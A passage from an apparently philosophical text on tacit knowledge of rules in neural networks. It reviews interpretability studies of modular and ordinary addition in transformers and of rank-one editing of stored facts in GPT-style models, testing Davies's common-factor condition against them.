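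Paraphrases pose the reverse problem. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see Paris's famous iron tower, travel to" consist largely of different tokens, and the embedding layer handles each token separately. It has no vector for the whole prompt that could be near to or far from another prompt's vector. It also can't register word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" receive the same set of token vectors, apart from any position information. If paraphrases come to have similar vectors, later layers must have made them similar.

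Budding describes word embeddings as containing information about context, and she cites studies of embeddings "at various stages of processing". That description fits the vectors in later layers, not those the embedding layer supplies. In her own account of the transformer, too, attention integrates context. Her condition therefore makes more sense as a requirement on the middle of the network, where different prompts about the Eiffel Tower may produce similar vectors and activate the same mechanism. The case of the ten detectors that feed one unit leaves this possibility open, since the middle layers could contain a common factor even if different prompts reach it by different routes.

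Vectors that are close together may also be processed differently. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only 0.2 apart, but a unit with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 0 turns on for the first and not the second. It also turns on for (5, 0.1), which is 4 away from the first. "Hot" and "cold" are likely to have similar vectors because they tend to occur in similar contexts, yet a model often has to treat them differently. The next layer's response depends on where a vector lies along particular directions, which distance measures only indirectly. Chalmers, in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, suggests that the organisation of a network's representational spaces is closely related to systematicity in the classical sense. On that view, we should examine how a whole space is organised as well as which inputs are close together.

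Nearness is a numerical form of family resemblance, because one vector can be close to a second, and the second to a third, while the first and third are far apart. Budding accepts Davies's premise that the patterns differ but rejects his inference that the processing must differ too. The examples with shared directions support this rejection, but they don't support nearness as the replacement. A more exact condition would be that the inputs a rule covers share, at some layer, a property that later layers respond to in the same way.

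### What "approximately" could mean

Approximate knowledge of a rule could mean that one component is at work in most cases but not all. In this sense, the original rule is only approximately true of the speaker who memorised "Fa". But even on Davies's strict condition, this speaker has tacit knowledge of a narrower rule, which is exactly true and covers the other nine sentences.

A component can also contribute to every case by different amounts, as when B changes a hidden unit's activity by 0.46 in one word and 0.10 in another. Davies requires only that the component help cause each transition, so this variation alone doesn't violate his condition. But the same damage will disrupt some words before others, which we wouldn't expect from the rule alone.

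Sometimes the approximation is in our statement of the rule. Berkeley found that the logic network's version of modus ponens does not depend on whether the second letter of the "if … then" premise and the letter in the conclusion are both negated or both unnegated. The training examples never required that distinction. The network may therefore have a definite rule that differs slightly from the one in logic textbooks.

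None of this helps with the cup, the flask and the tin, because no component is at work in all three and a narrower rule would have to leave out one of them. Davies's conclusion applies fully to networks organised like the one in this example. How many trained networks are organised this way is an empirical question, and the existence of distributed codes doesn't settle it.

To say that such a network has a rule to some degree, we need to choose a measure, and different measures can give different results. In the two-match look-up network, each hidden unit for a B-string is active for 36% of the B-strings, but removing any one of these units changes no pronunciation. The network therefore has a partial common factor for B if we measure how many B-strings activate each unit, but none if we measure the effect of removing a unit.

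We attribute a rule to a system to predict what happens when we interfere with it, so a more useful measure would be how often those predictions are correct. Suppose researchers identify a component for initial B and change it so that it should produce /v/. They find that 22 of the 25 B-strings change as predicted, but 3 of the other 100 strings also change. The predictions are then correct for 88% of the cases the rule covers and 97% of the rest. The researchers would have to identify the component before counting the results. Otherwise they could assemble one from whichever connections gave the best score, as we did with the 25 separate connections from B in the look-up table. They would also have to specify the level of description because, as Hahn and Chater point out, any computation can be made to look rule-based at some level.

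A network that has the letter-sound rules only approximately could be a better model of a reader than one that has them exactly. In at least some experiments, readers are slower with MOTH than with MUST, which suggests that people's knowledge of regular spellings may not be strictly systematic either. Davies's challenge is more serious for abilities that don't seem to vary in this way, such as understanding a familiar name combined with any familiar predicate.

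## Addition in a small transformer and in large language models

Addition has no exceptions, so a network that adds correctly could use the same mechanism for every sum. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in networks of very different sizes, starting with a transformer small enough that they could work out most of what its weights compute. That network performs modular addition: it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

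### Adding by turning a hand

On a clock face, each hour is 30°. Seven is at 210° and eight is at 240°, which add up to 450°. That is one full turn and another 90°, so the hand points to 3. Adding angles this way needs no separate check for whether the sum is over 12, because the hand passes 12 and keeps going.

A network has no hand to turn, but it can store the position of the hand's tip as two numbers. If we measure angles clockwise from the top of the clock, the cosine gives the height of the tip above the centre and the sine gives its distance to the right. Two trigonometric identities then give the position for a sum of angles:

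cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 7, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is about −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The tip is therefore level with the centre and as far to the right as it can go, which is three o'clock.

The network also has to turn this position into an answer. It can give each candidate answer, at angle z, the score

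cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z.

The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, but still 0.87 for 2 and 4. A second clock, whose hand moves 150° for each hour, helps separate them. It also gives 3 a score of 1, but gives 2 and 4 a score of −0.87. When we add the scores from both clocks, 3 gets a total of 2, its neighbours get 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers (1 and 5) get only 1.

### The waves in a trained network

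In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this procedure in a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 hidden units. The modulus was 113, and the input was two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. Each number was a single token, so the network had no access to digits. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

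They discovered the clocks with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of values into waves and measures the strength of each. They applied it to the embedding vectors of the numbers 0 to 112, for which 56 frequencies were possible. Only six had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used only five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the clock's hand makes 14 full turns as the number goes from 0 to 113. If all five clocks counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it about −2.

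The weights from the hidden units to the outputs also followed these waves. Ten directions of hidden activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, accounted for nearly all of what the outputs read from the hidden layer. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the activity was close to

44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y,

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers on that clock. The two coefficients are almost equal, as the identity for the cosine of a sum requires. Across the ten directions, the matching identity explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in activity.

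The researchers then removed waves from the network's outputs and measured its loss, a number that is 0 for perfect predictions and grows with the error. Removing any of the five waves raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, to about 0.00000007. This is an average over many pairs, but it is so small that even if all the error came from one pair, the network would still give that pair's correct answer a probability above 99.9%. The five waves are therefore enough to answer every sum in the test correctly.

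The ten directions are also necessary for good performance overall. When the researchers removed them from the hidden activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reported a similar test on small models that add and subtract in several artificial languages. In those models, too, five selected waves were both sufficient and necessary.

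This is good evidence for a causal common factor behind all the sums. The ablation can't show that the factor affects only addition, since the network does nothing else. The ten directions also lie close to the output, where an ablation would stop the network from adding even if it used a look-up table. Evidence from further inside the network helps with this second problem. The activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3%.

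The network's rule differs from the one taught in school. To add 100 and 50 with modulus 113, a pupil would get 150 and subtract 113 to reach 37. The network has no stage that represents 150 and no digits to carry. It should also make different mistakes. If we kept only the wave with frequency 14, the network should most easily confuse 37 with 29 and 45, because eight steps bring the hand of that clock almost exactly back to where it started. A pupil's answer is more likely to be off by one or ten. We could therefore tell the two procedures apart by damaging the network and examining its errors, as the reply to Quine requires.

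### A network that changes from memory to rule

The network began using the waves partway through training. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but failed on pairs it hadn't seen. It learned to answer new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by removing the five frequencies at different points in training and checking the network's answers to the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network didn't rely on these frequencies, which suggests that it had memorised the pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more damage, although the intact network still answered the training pairs correctly and failed on new ones. The memorised answers then faded, and performance on new pairs improved suddenly. On the training pairs, the same network went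 from working like List to working like Syst without its answers visibly changing.

The researchers attribute the change partly to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The waves need less total weight than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours them. Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). From this they correctly predicted that a network could also go back to memorising.

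### The clock and the pizza

A different procedure can produce the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add with modulus 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention layer gave every position the same fixed weight. The clock procedure has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention learned a procedure that doesn't need this multiplication.

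The "pizza" algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On our twelve-hour clock, 7 and 8 lie at 210° and 240°, so their midpoint lies at 225°. Doubling this angle gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45°, which also gives 3 when doubled. Since 45° and 225° are opposite directions, the midpoints of all pairs that sum to 3 lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, which is why the algorithm is named after a pizza.

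Unlike the clock, this procedure has trouble with numbers that are directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the correct answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but the midpoints of some pairs are very close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be nearly opposite on another.

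Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy with fewer didn't depend on the difference between the numbers. As they increased the influence of attention from none to normal, networks switched from pizza to clock, and some seemed to combine the two.

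In a pizza network, the common factor for all sums has to be the group of circles, because any single circle contributes almost nothing when two numbers are nearly opposite on it. Both networks conform perfectly to the rule for modular addition, and we can identify the parts at work in each, but their intermediate computations differ. Finding a mechanism for a rule in one network therefore doesn't show that another network with the same behaviour has it too.

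### Two procedures or one

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they seemed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. To add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, we can work separately with the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Divided by 3, 7 and 8 leave 1 and 2, which add up to 3, and this leaves a remainder of 0. Divided by 4, they leave 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The answer is 3, because it is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

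This can't work exactly with a modulus of 59 or 113, because both are prime. McCracken and colleagues found that the hidden units use an approximate version, in which each unit responds to a group of answers that lie near each other on one of the circles. On the circle with frequency 14 in Nanda's network, one group might be 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53. The groups differ from one frequency to another, and the correct answer is the number they share. The researchers found this pattern in simple networks and transformers with up to four layers. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

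Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined the layer where the clock and the pizza should differ. The total inputs to a network's hidden units should form a circle if the network had already added the angles, and fill a disc if it had only combined the two positions. The researchers found the disc in both kinds of network, including the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

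This is a serious objection to the clock as an account of the first steps. But the two kinds of network still responded differently when Zhong and colleagues removed circles, so they aren't interchangeable. Whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a general search method that two programs could carry out with different machine code. Davies's test applies to the components of a particular network, so a network doesn't pass it just by fitting a shared abstract description.

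Some networks may not use circles. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings by a strict measure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether the waves appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies are possible, and which one a model learns depends partly on the training method.

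### Many partial rules in large language models

Large language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text, and they use the same weights for it as for everything else they do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number was a single token.

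They first tested which parts of the model affect the answer by replacing one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and checking how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads (parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. In each of those MLP layers, about 200 hidden units, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for most of the effect.

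Each of these units tended to respond to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. A program that compared the units with a list of such patterns classified 91% of them. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics", a set of rough rules that give the exact answer only in combination.

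Suppose, for example, that the unit for 150 to 180 slightly raises the scores of those 31 numbers. A unit for even results raises the scores of 16 of them, and a unit for results ending in 8 raises only those of 158, 168 and 178. A fourth unit with a different range could then single out 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, although none of the four units computed it by itself.

Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers silenced all the units of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. In the second, they took a single problem, identified the patterns it fit and silenced the best examples of units for those patterns. This reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of units for patterns the problem didn't fit. In Pythia, silencing 25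 of the matching units per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

On this evidence, the component behind a heuristic is a common factor for a narrow rule, such as one that favours answers from 150 to 180 when the result falls in that range. No single unit is responsible for all sums. But the modest drop in the first experiment shows that the components overlap, since the model still solves most problems after losing one type. Nikankin and colleagues also report that some units fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern. They chose the list of patterns themselves, so they could have missed patterns that people don't readily recognise.

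### Numbers on a helix

A hidden unit can respond to a range of results only if its input represents both numbers in a form it can combine. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this representation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

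As the numbers increased, their vectors moved steadily in one direction and also went round four circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Nine values describe each number's place on this helix with four circles, two for each circle and one for the steady movement.

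The sum 36 + 59 shows what each circle could contribute.

| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total angle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 360° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

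The last circle would be enough for this sum if the model could measure angles perfectly. But on that circle 95 is only 3.6° from 94 and 96, so a small error could change the answer. The smaller circles separate neighbouring numbers much more clearly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by giving them a problem with a different first number, then replacing that number's vector with the one from the original problem. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the nine values of the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, while a general statistical summary with the same number of values raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much harm as removing the whole vector.

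Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They take this as evidence for the clock procedure, but acknowledge they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also found the helix for the sum less influential in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

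The helix is therefore a good candidate for a common factor in how the models represent numbers, since they use the same few directions for every number from 0 to 99. But it doesn't show that a single mechanism adds the numbers, because a helix for the sum could come from one operation or from hundreds of hidden units that each handle some of the cases.

### The rough size and the last digit

A trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, shows the work of addition divided differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's MLP layers with 30 million features. A feature is an artificial unit that is trained to be active only rarely and often responds to something people can recognise. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph of which features influenced which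 others on the way to the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two paths that a model used to add 36 and 59. On one, features for approximate values combined to give about 92. On the other, features for the last digits determined that the answer ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. According to the paper, the last-digit path works like a look-up table. One of its features becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

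Unlike List's memory, this table has an entry for each pair of digits rather than for each sum. Among the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. If the feature is active in all 200, it is a common factor for a small rule, that 6 and 9 give a final 5. Silencing it should make the last digit wrong in those sums, but leave the rough size of the answers intact and not affect the other 9,800 sums. An error in the approximate path should instead leave the last digit right and make the answer wrong by ten. For example, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85.

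The graphs describe the replacement model, which reproduces the original model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by changing features in the original model, and they say the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The trace of one sum is evidence that the two paths exist, but it can't establish that every sum uses them.

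### An adding module for numbers and months

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the best candidate for a single adding mechanism in a large language model. The candidate is a group of hidden units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The model also uses this group for questions about days and months. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and turns 14 into February. It uses the circles for ordinary numbers, although a circle that repeats every 12 would fit the months better.

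Within the module, a different cluster of units handles each circle. A unit in one of these clusters responds in much the same way whether the question is about numbers, days or months. When the researchers moved the result around all the circles at once during a question about months, the model's answer changed to match. They had to make the circles many times stronger than normal for this to work, so they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". A signal that strong might control the answer even if the model normally relied on other parts as well.

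Other studies also find that models reuse one mechanism for differently worded problems. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small transformer uses the same MLP layer to add two numbers whether the problem gives them directly or assigns them to letters first. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models solve word problems by forming an abstract representation of the operation and then computing the answer.

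### How far the accounts conflict

Many of the partial rules could be how waves appear when units are examined one at a time. Suppose a hidden unit's total input is cos(360° × (s − 165)/100), where s is the result, and its threshold is 0.58. It comes on when s is between 150 and 180, like the unit that Nikankin and colleagues found. It would also come on between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280, but another input that grows steadily with s, like the straight part of the helix, could help keep it off in those ranges. Similarly, a unit for answers that end in 8 responds to one part of the circle that repeats every ten numbers.

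The two paths in Claude also resemble this division, because the small circles represent the last digit, while the large circle and the straight part represent the rough size. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a related finding by Zhou and colleagues that MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and attention layers use fast waves for remainders. Because these results come from different models, they show only that the descriptions are compatible.

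The remaining disagreement is about causes. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models add without a single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they use the clock. The ablations of partial rules can't settle this, because if a cluster of units covers a whole circle and each unit responds to one part of it, silencing some of the units will harm some sums more than others, even though all the sums depend on the cluster.

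An experiment that removed the circle for last digits from the internal representation of the answer would be more informative. If the models combine the circles as the helix account suggests, the last digit should become less accurate in sums of every kind, while the rough size should stay about right. The circle would then be a common factor for the rule about last digits, but not for addition as a whole, which would also need the other circles. The individual hidden units would still fail the stricter condition that each piece must matter in every case. The two directions that define the circle might come close to meeting it, although the sine or the cosine is 0 for some numbers.

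Like the language models, the small transformer uses several waves together. But Nanda and colleagues could remove everything else from the small transformer without harming any sum, and none of these studies has shown anything as strong for the language models. Even the best accounts of the language models cover only numbers that fit into one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model like Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into digits, must need additional steps to put them together.

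## Editing a stored fact in a language model

A language model can work out 36 + 59 from the two numbers, but it can't work out from the words "Eiffel Tower" that the tower is in Paris. A model that correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" must have learned the answer during training and stored it somewhere in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores such a fact and then changed the fact. Their results bear on Davies's test because Budding uses them to argue that some language models have tacit knowledge.

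### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng and colleagues split a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in a city) and an object (Seattle). To find out which parts of a model supply "Seattle", they use a method they call causal tracing, in which they run the model three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the first run they record the activity at every token and layer. On the second they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which removes most of the information that identifies the landmark. On the third they add the noise again but restore the recorded activity at one token in one layer, and the later layers then work as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activity carried information that the answer depends on.

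They applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. On average, the model gave the right word a probability of 27.0%, which fell to 8.5% with the noise. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. This effect at the subject's name was a new discovery. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

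The researchers then restored the outputs of the MLP layers and the attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer usually made little difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the end of the subject's name, restoring MLP layers recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention layers recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model add stored information about the subject when they process its name, and that attention later copies this information to the position where it is used. Some facts don't fit this pattern. When the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. But the average traces looked similar in two other models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

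### An MLP layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat the second of an MLP layer's two sets of weights, a matrix W, as a memory. The hidden activity at the end of the subject's name serves as a key k, and the layer's output Wk is the value stored under that key. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they need a matrix that turns the tower's key k* into a new value v* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The best solution in the least-squares sense is

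W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the researchers want the layer to give and the value it gives now. The matrix C records how the hidden units' activities vary together across the existing keys. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 samples of activity on Wikipedia text. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row. Such a matrix has rank one, so the method is called rank-one editing.

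A layer with two hidden units shows what C is for. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8). The weights to an output for Paris are (1, 0.5), and those to an output for Rome are (0, 0). Both landmarks then give Paris a total of 1. Transferring the weight of 1 from Paris to Rome would move the tower, but the Louvre would then give Paris 0.4 and Rome 0.6, so it would move too. If these are the only two keys, C⁻¹k* is (1, −0.75). The formula subtracts this row from the weights for Paris, leaving (0, 1.25), and adds it to those for Rome, making (1, −0.75). The tower now gives Paris 0 and Rome 1, while the Louvre still gives Paris 1 and Rome 0. A real layer handles many more keys than it has hidden units, so the formula can limit such side effects but not prevent them all.

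The researchers obtain the key by placing several short openings before the name and averaging the hidden activity at the end of the name. They search for the new value, a vector that makes "Rome" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's output. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

### How far an edit reaches

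To test their edits, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as one that places a university in Glasgow instead of Ankara. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, both for the edited prompt and for paraphrases of it. They also tested neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original true answer, such as organisations with headquarters in Ankara. For these, the model should still give the true answer a higher probability than the new one. The table compares rank-one editing with fine-tuning, which here means ordinary training on the false statement.

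| Model | Edited prompt: new answer ahead | Paraphrases: new answer ahead | Neighbours: true answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, rank-one edit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

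Fine-tuning also made the models repeat the new answer for subjects it didn't belong to. Rank-one editing changed the answers to nearly all the paraphrased prompts and lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by only about three or four points. These scores compare only two answers, so a model can pass even if the new answer isn't its first choice.

Some of the text that edited models produce is consistent with what the new fact implies. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one model generated text that placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that placed Loch Lomond nearby. The edits mentioned neither the basilica nor the lake. The choice of layer matters. When the researchers changed attention weights instead, the model put the tower in Rome for the original prompt but still described it as a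 symbol of France.

Other samples are less coherent. After an edit changed Garth Knox's birthplace to Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt but that he was born in Hanover. After another edit credited Microsoft with the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that have no basis. Edits also work only in one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tests the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, the method's limitations surprised many people in the field.

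The one-way effect makes sense if the edit is stored under the subject's key. A prompt about the sights of Paris that doesn't name the Eiffel Tower never produces that key, so the changed weights have little effect. In Evans's terms, an edited fact lies somewhere between a belief and tacit knowledge, since it affects much of what the model writes after the tower's name but not what it writes leading up to that name.

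### Budding's case for a common factor

Rank-one edits largely carry over to paraphrases and leave unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if they changed a causal common factor. Budding therefore concludes that the edited MLP layer functions as a kind of common factor. She combines this conclusion with her weaker condition on inputs to argue that at least some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

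She gives several reasons for caution. Perfect systematicity would mean scores of 100% for both paraphrases and unrelated facts. Some edits may miss the common factor, or the factors may overlap. A fact may also be spread over several layers, some of them redundant, in which case tracing would find only part of it. She notes that GPT-J is an early model and thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models also acquire tacit knowledge, but that is an extrapolation. More generally, she doubts whether current intervention methods always support causal conclusions.

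The edits did less damage to the neighbours than her first caution suggests. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer the higher probability for only 78.1% of the neighbours, so the damage is the 2.7-point drop from that score, not the full gap from 100%.

The figures for paraphrases, however, are weaker evidence than they seem. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so if a prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower", the activity at "Tower" is the same whether the prompt continues "is in" or "stands in the city of", and the edited layer must produce the same new value. Only text before the name can change the key. CounterFact puts unrelated text there but always keeps the exact wording of the subject. The prompts share a property inside the model, as Davies requires, but they share it because they contain the same name. Replacing the name with a description, such as "Paris's famous iron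 tower", would be a harder test.

The edited fact also may not have the kind of pattern that a common factor is supposed to match. The rule for initial B covers 25 different strings, whereas the fact about the Eiffel Tower covers one landmark in many wordings. List, the reader who memorised 125 pronunciations, presumably recognises BIN in capitals, in handwriting and on a shop sign. If List's memorised pronunciation of BIN changed to "din", List would say "din" however the word was written, and the pronunciation of BUS would not change. List would therefore pass the same test as the edited model without knowing any letter-sound rule.

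Davies defines tacit knowledge relative to a pattern, so Budding can still say that the model has tacit knowledge of this one fact. But a memory with a separate key for each landmark is a look-up table for landmarks. Changing one entry can't show that the model handles the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate in the same way.

### Edits that succeed in the wrong layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing finds the best place for an edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J states correctly and made rank-one edits at nine layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

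The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

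The first comparison may have left too little variation for tracing to explain, since the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these versions, the choice of layer left much of the variation unexplained, accounting for only 58.5% on average, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The researchers caution that the result may not hold for models larger than GPT-J.

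Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact", although only some do. Because the layers' outputs add up, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues think tracing may still correctly show where a model carries information about a fact, but that this is a different question from where an edit will work.

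An edit can create a common factor where there was none, which is a problem for Davies's test. The look-up network for the 125 strings has no component for initial B. Suppose we add a hidden unit that turns on whenever the first letter is B, sends −1 to /b/ and sends 1 to a new output unit for /v/. All 25 B-strings now begin with /v/, and no other string changes. It looks as if we rewrote a rule, but 25 separate units had produced the old pronunciations.

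Rank-one editing changes existing weights instead of adding a unit, but the same doubt applies. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a language model that isn't a transformer, notes that the method treats any linear transformation as a memory. If any linear layer can serve as a memory, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact before. It does show that different prompts share a property at that layer and that later layers respond to that property in the same way. We would learn more about the original mechanism by removing it and checking whether the model loses the answer in every wording but still answers questions about other landmarks correctly.

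The vector at the end of the subject's name may be a better candidate for the common factor than any single MLP layer. It contains the sum of what the layers have added so far, so it can play the same role even if each fact is spread over different layers.

### One map for many subjects

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, started from this vector and looked for a pattern more like a letter-sound rule. The relation "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet and the tuba player Carol Jantsch to the tuba. If a model answers such questions by one procedure, the same calculation should lead from each musician's vector to the right instrument. They proposed the simple form

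o ≈ βWs + b,

where s is the subject's vector in a middle layer and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject of a relation. The number β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J in all relations, corrects for the fact that W underestimates the size of the changes.

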